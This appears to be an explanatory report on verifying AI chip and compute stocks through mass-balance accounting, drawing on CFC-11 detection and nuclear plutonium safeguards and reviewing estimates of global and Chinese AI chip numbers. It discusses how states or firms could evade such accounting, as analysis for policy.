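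According to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, China's environment ministry disputed the atmospheric findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties. The science news service idw writes that factory inspections found only very small amounts of banned substances compared with what the air measurements implied, although the authorities reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities. An auditor who saw only the inspection results might have concluded that the atmospheric estimate was wrong.

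Annual global emissions then fell by 18 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019, to 52 gigagrams. NOAA (2021), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, describes this as a return to the level before 2012. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021) reports that the concentration in the atmosphere also fell faster in 2019 and 2020. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) found that the region's emissions were down to 5.0 ± 1.0 gigagrams in 2019, no higher than before 2013. The timing is strong evidence of deliberate production, because publishing a paper would not make the foam in old walls leak less. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, calls the episode the treaty's first known substantive violation.

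The balance still measured only the gas that escaped. Foam releases its CFC-11 slowly, so the factories had probably made more than had reached the atmosphere. Detection also took about five years, from the start of the rise to the paper that reported it. But the producers could not have prevented detection by falsifying their records. CFC-11 mixes throughout the atmosphere within a few years, and anyone with a flask and a good laboratory can sample it in Hawaii, in Greenland or at the South Pole.

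### How much plutonium could go missing?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Where possible, its inspectors count separate, identifiable objects, a method called item counting. For example, they count spent fuel assemblies, which are bundles of used fuel rods from a reactor. Two assemblies from a common type of reactor contain roughly enough plutonium for a bomb. An inspector who finds 99 assemblies where there should be 100 knows without statistics that something is wrong.

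Counting items stops working at a reprocessing plant, which chops up the fuel and dissolves it to extract the plutonium. The plutonium moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid and later becomes a powder. Inspectors have to use bulk measurement, estimating the amount from volumes, samples and radiation readings, all of which have errors. AI chips are items, but chip-hours of useful work are closer to a bulk quantity.

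At the end of an accounting period, the plant's staff measure the stock and compare it with the records:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The nuclear industry calls a residual "material unaccounted for", or MUF. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) describes how inspectors combine the errors in separate measurements into a standard error for the whole balance, much as hydrologists do.

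Measurement error makes MUF positive in some years and negative in others even if nothing is missing, so inspectors need a threshold for raising an alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 1.645σ produces a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. Suppose now that somebody removes some plutonium. MUF will scatter around the amount removed instead of around zero. To catch the loss 95 per cent of the time, that amount has to be another 1.645σ above the threshold. The smallest loss that satisfies both conditions is:

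detection limit = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT applied this formula to Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) reviews his argument. The IAEA's goal is to detect a loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, about enough for a bomb, within a month. Rokkasho would handle about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium a year. If the balance is accurate to 1 per cent, σ is 75 kilograms and the detection limit is 246 kilograms, more than 30 times the goal.

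Inspectors would raise the alarm at a MUF of 123 kilograms, and taking 8 kilograms would increase the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6. Lyman argues that inspectors should tolerate more false alarms because the theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium could be catastrophic, but tolerating more would help very little here. If inspectors treated every positive MUF as an alarm, they would have a false alarm in half of all years, and a loss of 8 kilograms would trigger an alarm only 54 per cent of the time. To meet the original standard, they would need to reduce σ to about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03 per cent of the plutonium passing through.

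Lyman found little progress in the 15 years after Miller's paper. In 2001 the IAEA still expected an error of 1 per cent at reprocessing plants. The agency had once used a relaxed target, based on what its instruments could realistically detect, but later dropped it. Lyman suggests that dropping the target may have been a way to conceal how poorly the method performed, though some people took it as a sign of stricter standards.

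### Taking a little at a time

Closing the balance more often lowers the detection limit, because less material passes through in each period. Rokkasho would handle about 144 kilograms in a week, and 1 per cent of that is only 1.4 kilograms. Miller calculated that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of a bomb's worth.

A thief could instead take about 155 grams a week, which adds up to 8 kilograms in a year. That is roughly a tenth of the weekly standard error, so it would be practically undetectable in any one balance. Inspectors can add the weekly balances together, but how much this helps depends on whether the errors are random or repeat every week. The following figures assume a 1 per cent error and ignore the error in measuring the plutonium inside the plant, which would make detection harder.

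| Balance | Standard error (kg) | Alarm threshold (kg) | Detection limit (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 52 weeks added, random errors | 10 | 17 | 34 |
| 52 weeks added, same error every week | 75 | 123 | 246 |

Even if every error were random, someone could remove several bombs' worth of material in a year with a fair chance of escaping notice. If an instrument always reads 1 per cent high, weekly balances give no more information than the yearly one. Bonner and colleagues estimate random and systematic errors separately for this reason, and inspectors look for trends across a series of balances as well as for large single values.

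Weekly inventories are impractical because cleaning out the equipment, measuring the contents and resolving discrepancies takes about a week. Near-real-time accountancy estimates the material inside a plant without shutting it down. Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, had such a system, which its operator and European inspectors described as fully operational in 2001. Yet a pipe there leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed. By the time the leak became public in 2005, it had released liquid containing 190 kilograms of plutonium inside the plant.

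Several of the safety instruments were faulty, and the earliest warning came from the plant's safeguards department, which found too large a difference between the material sent to the plant and the material measured there. The balance revealed a real loss, but the loss was more than 20 times the amount the IAEA aims to detect and was found much later than the IAEA's goal allows.

### Sixty-nine kilograms in the gloveboxes

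Plutonium missing from the accounts may still be in the plant. At a Japanese factory in Tokaimura that made reactor fuel from plutonium, the amount unaccounted for had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994, six years after the plant opened. Powder had been sticking to equipment and collecting in cracks and corners inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle plutonium.

The operator, PNC, could measure the powder in place, but with an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or roughly 10 kilograms on 69. Even if powder explained the whole MUF, inspectors could not exclude the loss of a bomb's worth. The IAEA asked PNC to cut open the gloveboxes and measure the powder directly. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the dispute public. PNC then shut the plant down and spent $100 million on cleaning out the old gloveboxes and installing new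 ones. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kilograms.

So at least 59 of the 69 kilograms had an innocent explanation. The rest could still have been more than 8 kilograms, and further arithmetic would not have shown whether it was powder, measurement error or theft.

Recovering the material is much better evidence than revising the accounts. In 2003 Japan admitted that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than the incoming fuel should have contained, nearly 3 per cent of the plutonium processed there since 1977. A few months later it attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to discarded metal cladding and 29 to radioactive decay, leaving 59 unexplained. Decay is a legitimate term because some plutonium turns into americium, but Lyman questions how anyone could know the waste figures so precisely. The revision may be correct, but it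 has the same weakness as a groundwater term that hydrologists choose to make a water budget balance.

### Why inspectors add seals and cameras

Much of the data in a plutonium account comes from the plant's operator, who could falsify it. An operator who removes 8 kilograms and overstates the closing stock by the same amount does not change the material unaccounted for (MUF). To guard against this, inspectors measure randomly chosen items themselves and compare the results with the operator's, as Bonner and colleagues describe. The inspectors look for large differences in single items and for a smaller average difference across many items.

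Independent measurements are hard to obtain. Inspectors often use portable detectors in plants where conditions vary and the contents of a container may be uneven, so their errors can be larger than theory predicts. At Rokkasho, the IAEA shared an analytical laboratory with the operator to save money, which Lyman thinks could allow tampering. The team that designed the safeguards there said open cooperation between the agency, the government and the operator was the most important factor in their success, but a government that was diverting plutonium would be unlikely to cooperate in that way.

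Seals and cameras make inspectors less dependent on the accounts. Once inspectors have measured and sealed a container, they can count it as a single item on later visits. A broken seal is a warning even if somebody took too little plutonium for a balance to reveal. A camera can record a container leaving through a door, however uncertain the estimate of the total stock is. Inspectors still need the balance because neither device measures how much plutonium is in a tank, and a thief might find a route that the cameras don't cover.

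### Evidence the suspects could not alter

Lyman describes several cases in which large amounts of material were unaccounted for, but none in which the discrepancy uncovered a theft. This is weak evidence that nobody stole anything, since the method would have missed most small thefts.

Better precision only partly explains why a balance worked for CFC-11. By the inspectors' formula, the detection limit for a rise in emissions was about 16 gigagrams a year (3.3 × 5), more than the rise of 13 that Montzka and colleagues found. A true rise of 13 would have stayed below the alarm threshold about one time in six. The finding became convincing because the difference between the hemispheres, air measurements in Hawaii and readings from stations near China all supported it.

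None of those measurements depended on the producers' honesty. Farmers in Jordan could break meters or leave wells off the register, but they could not easily hide green fields from satellites or a falling water table from monitoring wells. At Thorp, the accountants worked for the operator, but it had no reason to conceal a leak from itself.

For hidden AI chips, the nearest equivalent to an atmosphere that outsiders can sample may be the chip factories' production records, provided that neither the smuggler nor the eventual owner can change those records.

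## Which quantities in AI development are conserved?

A mass balance needs a conserved quantity, one that cannot appear or vanish inside the boundary without leaving a record. Chips, electricity and cooling water meet this condition, but data and algorithms do not. Computation is harder to classify because operations cannot be stored, although the hours in which chips could have been working can be added up.

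An auditor also needs a quantity that is closely tied to the AI work a rule restricts. Electricity and water are the best conserved candidates, but they are only loosely tied to that work.

### Chips

The balance for chips is the simplest:

stock now = earlier stock + made or imported − exported − retired

Because chips are durable, separate objects, inspectors can count them as items, like nuclear fuel assemblies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests an international registry on this basis, to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. A secret factory could make "ghost chips" that never enter the registry, but the paper argues that a secret factory making chips near the state of the art would be very hard to build. It also describes underreporting by existing factories as unlikely, and suggests looking for undeclared purchases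 of manufacturing materials. This would in effect be a second mass balance, with materials going in and chips coming out.

Retirement is probably the weakest term. If an owner reports a thousand chips as scrapped but keeps running them somewhere else, the account still balances, so inspectors would need to see the scrapped chips.

The number of chips is also better conserved than their usefulness. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers a state-backed evader who removes high-capacity memory from other devices and solders it onto AI chips. Each chip could then hold more of a model, but the number of chips would stay the same.

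### Chip-hours

A chip that stands idle tonight can't do twice as much tomorrow to make up for it, just as a hotel can't sell last night's empty rooms. A balance of operations would therefore have flows but no reservoir. An auditor can add up the chips' time instead:

chip-hours available = declared use + idle time + overhead + residual

Overhead covers repairs, restarts and tests. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which introduced the term "compute accounting" for customers of cloud companies, describes a similar "compute budget" equal to the computing power of a rented cluster multiplied by the length of the rental. The customer divides that budget among jobs.

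The data centre has a million chip-hours available, of which its owner has declared 800,000. If inspectors confirm 130,000 chip-hours of idle time and 50,000 of overhead, the residual is 20,000, enough to run 1,000 chips for 20 hours. The residual would be negative if the declared work needed 1.1 million chip-hours, which would mean the owner had either exaggerated the work or left some chips off the register.

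A developer could use this identity to show that it did not train a large model, which nobody can show directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the developer verify everything its chips did and show that the total matches the capacity of its data centres, which would leave no capacity for a forbidden training run. The proof has to cover idle and disconnected chips as well.

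Counting operations directly would be better, since many proposed rules set their limits in operations, but Baker and colleagues warn that there is no simple way to deduce how fast a chip is computing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the conversion:

operations = peak rate × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation, the share of its peak operations that a chip achieves, can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. An H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a million H100-hours could mean 3.6 × 10²² operations at 1 per cent utilisation or 3.2 × 10²⁴ at 90 per cent.

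Even an honest count depends on which operations the developer includes. During training, chips often recalculate intermediate results instead of keeping them in memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An auditor who did not know about the repeated work would find 5 × 10²⁴ operations unaccounted for.

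A trained model remains after the operations that produced it are over. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines a model's training compute as all the computation that fed into it, including the preparation of its data. This is a sensible measure for one model, but it is not conserved. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ operations to train a base model, then adapts two copies of it using 10²³ operations each. Each adapted model has a training compute of 1.01 × 10²⁵. Together they have 2.02 × 10²⁵, nearly twice the 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations that the chips performed, because the sum counts the base model's operations twice. An auditor who added up the training compute of a company's models could conclude that it owned far more chips than it did.

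### Electricity

For electricity, a law of nature guarantees the balance:

grid supply + on-site generation = chips + other equipment + cooling and losses + change in batteries

*Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021) points out that most of this energy ends up as waste heat. The company Qarnot heats residential buildings by installing cloud computers in them, and *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) describes these machines as thermally equivalent to electric radiators. Inspectors could therefore check a suspicious power meter's reading against the heat leaving the building.

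Electricity companies already use this kind of balance to find hidden loads. The flow through an upstream meter should equal the total through the meters below it, plus line losses. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. BC Hydro, the local utility, compared readings from about 9,000 devices to locate the theft, and eventually cut it by more than 80 per cent. Parshall estimates that a typical site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling.

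The growers left a residual because they were stealing electricity. A hidden data centre that pays its electricity bill leaves none, since its consumption is included in both the electricity supplied and the electricity billed. To detect it, somebody would have to notice that the customer's pattern of electricity use resembled a data centre's.

Even a perfect electricity balance does not reveal how many operations the chips performed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ran matrix multiplications on one Nvidia A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. Energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold difference. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power between about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

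The range exaggerates the problem somewhat. Most of it, a factor of 13.5, comes from the number format, so the comparison counts an 8-bit operation as equal to a much more precise 32-bit one. The case at the low end also involved multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful. When Kimpson and colleagues looked at only one 16-bit format, the range shrank to a factor of two.

Much of that remaining factor comes from the data. Transistors use energy when they switch, and some numbers make more of them switch than others. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports differences in power of up to 67 per cent on an A100 running the same algorithm on matrices of the same size. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the chip was about 4 per cent slower in the high-power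 case, so it drew more power while doing slightly less computation.

Software also affects how much energy a computation uses. On Nvidia's GB200, users can change one setting to replace ordinary 32-bit matrix multiplication with a combination of 16-bit multiplications. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports that this made large matrix multiplications about 40 per cent more power-efficient. Even an idle chip uses substantial energy. By the figures in *The 1/W Law* (2026), an idle H100 draws about half as much power as a busy one.

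Power is much more informative once an auditor knows what the chip is running. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) found that, for a given chip, number format and batch size (how many examples the chip processes together), utilisation predicts power to within about 1 per cent. This relationship is like the rating curve of a stream gauge, except that the chip's owner can alter it at will by changing the number format or batch size.

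A meter for the whole building also measures the electricity used for cooling and other overheads, which is another unknown. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) calculates that 256 H100s need 0.39 megawatts in an efficient new facility and 0.59 in a typical company data centre in a hot climate. By the same ratios, an efficient facility drawing 0.59 megawatts could hold 384 chips, and its owner could hide 128 of them by persuading the auditor that its cooling was poor.

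### Cooling water

Cooling water is the one candidate that hydrologists could audit with the instruments they already have, and it is nearly useless for the purpose. A data centre's water budget might close to the last litre, but water is one step further from the computing than electricity is. *Scout* (2026) gives the usual formula:

water used on site = water factor of the site × electricity used by the computers

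The water factor depends on the cooling system and the climate. Based on figures in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, a megawatt of computing would use 43,000 to 72,000 litres a day with evaporative cooling in a hot climate, but might use almost none with electric chillers. A water meter reading of zero therefore can't rule out a data centre of any size. A high reading suggests that the building is giving off a lot of heat, but the source could be ordinary web servers or a factory.

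### Data, algorithms and people

It is possible to write a balance for files:

copies now = earlier copies + copies received + copies made inside − copies deleted

A mass balance for files has no term for exports, because sending a file abroad removes nothing. Any number of copies could be made inside the country, and making them costs almost nothing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts files with computing power, which two people cannot use at the same time.

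Algorithms are harder still. Besides copying one, a researcher can think of it independently, in which case nothing has crossed the boundary.

Researchers are conserved, in that a company's staff today are its earlier staff plus those it hired minus those who left. But expertise isn't conserved, since many people can learn to do AI research, as Baker and colleagues note, and those who already can don't spend all their time on it. A headcount is also a poor measure of what a team can achieve, and governments that respect civil liberties can't track people the way they might track chips.

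### Why chips are the usual choice

The table gives Baker and colleagues' full ratings for specialisation and physical footprint. They do not rate conservation, so the last column is this report's addition.

| Resource | Specialised to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint | Conserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (high-end AI chips) | Relatively | Relatively large | Chips yes, operations no |
| Data | Somewhat | Small | No |
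| Algorithms | Relatively | Small | No |
| Staff | Somewhat | Medium | People yes, expertise no |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large | Yes |
| Water | No | Varies | Yes |

They choose compute mainly because inspectors could account for it with the least intrusion. The more specialised a resource is, the less inspectors need to learn about unrelated activities. A full account of a country's electricity would have to cover its steelworks, hospitals and homes.

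Electricity is the next best candidate. AI data centres use an unusual amount of power for their size, and large ones often have their own substations or an adjacent power plant. But an owner can spread the chips over many sites, and tracing a power plant's output to all its uses is hard. Baker and colleagues still see electricity as one way to measure how many hours known chips were active.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also chooses compute, using different criteria. It rates compute as easy to detect, easy to keep from unauthorised users, easy to quantify and made by few producers. No other input gets the top rating on all four. Harack and colleagues also prefer compute, because verifiable controls are easier to place on a physical asset than on data or algorithms. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three works rely on the fact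 that chips are physical objects, and Miles Brundage is an author of at least two of them. The ratings are also judgements rather than measurements. Still, no other row of the table seems a sensible choice for an auditor.

### Compute is not a substance

One might object that the comparison with hydrology fails because water is a substance and compute is not. Mass is conserved, so if 50 mm of rain is really missing from a river basin, it must be somewhere, perhaps in the rock or in the next valley, and hydrologists can look for it. Missing chip-hours don't exist anywhere, so on this view a gap in a compute balance lacks the physical basis that makes a gap in a water budget worth investigating.

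The same arithmetic works for quantities that aren't substances, such as time. A week has 168 hours. If someone slept for 56 of them, worked for 40 and can account for another 60, they must have spent the remaining 12 doing something. Likewise, in any hour a chip is running declared work, running something else, under repair or idle. Baker and colleagues describe compute accounting as a comparison of "sources of compute" with "uses of compute". Such a comparison is valid only if it includes every source and use.

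Unlike a water budget, an account of AI computing has no law of nature to guarantee that its list of terms is complete. If groundwater seeps into a basin and nobody has listed it as an inflow, it still has to go somewhere. It swells the river, evaporates or raises the water table, and any of these can upset a term that hydrologists measure. An unregistered data centre doing unregistered work leaves the computing account balanced because, like smuggled chips in a national account, it is missing from both sides.

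Parshall distinguishes completeness (the auditor knows about every relevant chip) from correctness (the known chips are doing what their owner declared). The chip-hour identity can test correctness, but the auditor needs other evidence, such as factory records, to establish completeness.

What counts as a use on the list also depends partly on definition. A chip can be "in use" while doing very little, whereas evaporated water has left the river however it is classified. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* found that AMD's MI210 showed 100 per cent utilisation at every batch size, because its counter records only whether the chip is active. When measured by the arithmetic performed, utilisation in the same study started at around 1 per cent for the smallest batches. An owner with something to hide could therefore enter many hours as legitimate use without lying about whether the chips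 were on.

Physical laws can still help with completeness, because undeclared chips need electricity as much as declared ones do. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s in their servers draw about 16 kilowatts, or about 26 with cooling, which is as much as about 20 American households use. But if the owner generated that power privately, the utility's account would balance without revealing the chips.

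## How well can the world's AI chips be counted?

The best records of an AI chip date from its manufacture, when only a handful of companies handle it. After that it may pass between owners and countries several times, and when it breaks down, often only the owner knows. The best-known public estimate puts sales from 2022 through 2025 at about 20 million H100e, but no public record shows where all those chips are or how many still work.

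### From the wafer to the data centre

TSMC makes the logic dies for most AI chips on silicon wafers, then joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a step called advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. An auditor who could read these four companies' order books could calculate an upper limit on the number of chips built from their parts. Chips made in Chinese factories would need a separate account.

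Wafer records give the loosest limit, because phones and PCs use the same wafers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four leading American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used only about 11 per cent of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025. If 1 per cent of the remaining wafers secretly went into AI chips, AI chip output would rise by about 8 per cent.

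Packaging and memory give a tighter limit, since almost all of both goes into AI chips. The same four designers took 80 to 85 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging once supply eased in 2025, and nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of that year. A large secret order would be hard to fit into what was left. But the amount of memory doesn't determine the number of chips. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes and its H200 has 141, so the same memory could have gone into one B300 or two H200s. Buyers can also stockpile memory. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls closed off that market, and chips containing those stacks could appear much later.

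Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue every quarter, but seldom the number of chips they sell. In an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, an American research centre, explains that chip designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and the designer's accounts cover only its own sale.

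Customs categories are too broad to show which country an AI chip went to. According to World Trade Atlas, an unofficial trade-data website, the product codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. Many chips also cross borders inside other goods. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), a think-tank paper, estimates that the United States must import about 15 per cent of the world's chips, yet its reported chip imports are only 3 per cent of the world total. Most of the rest presumably arrive inside servers, phones and other equipment. The world total is also inflated, because chips sent from Hong Kong to mainland China count as exports.

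Epoch AI combines customs records with domestic production figures and estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. These shares must depend partly on judging which shipments contained AI chips.

Installed chips are harder to find than sold ones. Researchers look for data centres in satellite images and company statements. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the capacity of the world's AI supercomputers. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 per cent of global AI computing power, at 86 sites. An auditor who subtracted the chips at those sites from the chips sold would have a residual of more than half. Nearly all of it is presumably in ordinary data centres that nobody has surveyed yet, so the residual is useless as evidence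 of hiding. Coverage of China is especially poor. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures they use as a lower bound because those figures include only verified systems.

### From revenue to chips

Companies publish revenue more readily than chip numbers, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold by dividing revenue by price. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in about $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts the price of the first widely sold model at $33,000 to $42,000, which implies 262,000 to 333,000 chips. At about 2.5 H100e each, they equal roughly 650,000 to 830,000 H100e.

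Most of the error comes from the price and the split between chip models. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown by model, so Epoch AI estimates one from executives' remarks to investors. It takes prices from press reports and analysts, and has to allow for some of the revenue coming from whole servers. For several chip designers, it then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges.

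To count Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's revenue, because Google buys the chips from Broadcom. It then estimates the price per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,000 at a 50 per cent margin and about $2,860 at 65 per cent. Epoch AI considers both margins plausible, and the lower one implies over 40 per cent more chips for the same revenue.

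Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, publishes how many units it makes and sells, so a small mass balance is possible. In 2025 it made 127,673 and sold 117,436, so about 10,000 should have gone into its warehouse. Growth rates in the same annual report imply that in 2024 it made about 25,000 and sold about 39,000. Epoch AI attributes the extra 14,000 to small, cheap chips for use outside data centres. But the published totals cover all of Cambricon's products, so the company may instead have sold chips it made in earlier years. Outside estimates that it shipped 25,000 to 26,000 AI chips in 2024 support Epoch AI's explanation. Still, the figure of 14,000 cheap chips was calculated by subtraction, like the groundwater in a lake budget.

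Companies occasionally disclose enough to test the estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total is 2 per cent too low, because the two errors nearly cancel. Its estimate of computing power is about 7 per cent too low, because it undercounts the Blackwells, which are faster.

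The test is not fully independent, because Epoch AI had already adjusted its Hopper prices partly to fit Huang's figures. Epoch AI also had to halve the figure of 6 million Blackwells on Huang's slide, because he had counted each chip's two dies separately.

Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon was much less accurate. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based largely on evidence from two big data centres, and it had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips they held. The data published with *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* include a note that Epoch AI was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million. In February Amazon disclosed that the number was 1.4 million, and Epoch AI corrected its estimate. The error of 1.1 million chips was equal to about 730,000 H100e, more than all the computing power that China is thought to have bought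 legally from foreign chip designers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. The later figure is about 20 million, including over 10 million sold in 2025. Most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges for particular chips run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times it. Applied to the total, that would give a range of 13 to 30 million. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because errors for different designers partly cancel and the ranges for Nvidia, the largest, are tighter. But a price error repeated in every quarter doesn't cancel. The total also omits designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks they account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but that could still be about 2 million H100e.

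The figure of 20 million is already well out of date. Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If 2026 sales are 2.5 times those of 2025, in line with the recent trend, they will add at least 25 million H100e and bring the total to more than 45 million.

### Chips that fail or leave service

The 20 million figure is the total number of chips sold, including any that no longer work. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years, but it doesn't subtract retired chips because it thinks they make little difference while sales are growing so fast. ChinaTalk makes no allowance for burnt-out chips either.

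Epoch AI's sales figures mostly support this. Its table lists chips equivalent to about 280,000 H100e for 2022 and about 1.3 million for 2023. Even if all of these chips had stopped working by the end of 2025, the total of 20 million H100e would fall by only 8 per cent. The true figure would be slightly higher, because the table has no entries for Amazon, AMD or Huawei before 2024. A plain count of chips shipped would fall by about 16 per cent, because the chips from those two years were slower and it took more than 3 million of them to supply that 8 per cent.

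Retirements will matter more in a few years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If those chips last three to six years, they will leave service between 2028 and 2031, when sales may be growing more slowly. If 5 per cent of a stock of 45 million H100e failed each year (an arbitrary rate), the loss would be about 2.3 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of the total in China. An auditor who didn't know the normal failure rate couldn't tell whether an owner was reporting too many chips as broken.

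The rate may also differ between owners. Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, as ChinaTalk points out, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

### Adding up China's chips

ChinaTalk's estimate for China shows what happens when someone combines good records with poor ones. Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese firms had bought, smuggled, made or reached over a network:

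| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent range (H100e) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales estimates from company accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulations |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and analysts' estimates |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation |
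| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

None of these is a physical count, but legal imports come closest. Nvidia designed several models especially for China, so there is little doubt where they went. Most of the uncertainty concerns the older A100, which Nvidia sold all over the world.

Huawei's chips make up more than three-quarters of the domestic estimate. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is about 800,000 Huawei Ascend chips, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have meant only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had also relied on imported dies and memory. If the lower figure covered every Ascend, ChinaTalk's domestic total would fall by at least 370,000 H100e, to below the bottom of its range. It is also uncertain whether the Chinese chips perform as advertised.

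Zakaria modelled smuggling and remote access, which make up 52 per cent of the total. For smuggled chips, he combined another group's estimate for 2024 with his own simulation for 2025. For remote access, he simulated the capacity of known overseas data centres and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones.

The range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends are close to the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures, and all four estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. Taking the square root of the sum of the squared errors, as hydrologists do, gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. This is approximate because the four ranges are lopsided and the errors may not be independent.

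Other totals for China are lower, though they may not cover the same chips. *Weekly*, a chip-industry newsletter, quotes a New York Times figure of about 1.16 million H100e for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk gives a figure of about 1.8 million inside China. If the New York Times figure excludes smuggled chips, that would explain about two-thirds of the difference.

According to a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article, a Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a million billion operations a second, but the comment doesn't say which number format the operations use. The total equals about 1.6 million H100s if they are 16-bit, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if they are 8-bit. It therefore can't confirm ChinaTalk's estimate unless the speech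 specifies the format.

### Two estimates of 2.8 million

Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, approached the question from the other side. Without seeing Zakaria's total, he estimated how much work China's AI companies do and how many chips they would need for it:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e for inference

431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000 H100e with training

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e in all

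Serving chatbots, business customers, recommendation algorithms, surveillance and other uses would take 237,000 H100e running continuously. Some parts of this total are little more than guesses. Corvino is least confident in the 45,000 H100e he allows for government surveillance, military and industrial systems. He divides the total by 0.55 because he thinks chips deployed for inference are busy only 55 per cent of the time.

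To estimate computing for training, he starts with the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. He multiplies this by 1.5, because he believes Chinese developers understate their computing, then extrapolates to other companies and kinds of model to get about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips are active for four months of the year and busy 80 per cent of that time, each supplies 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training.

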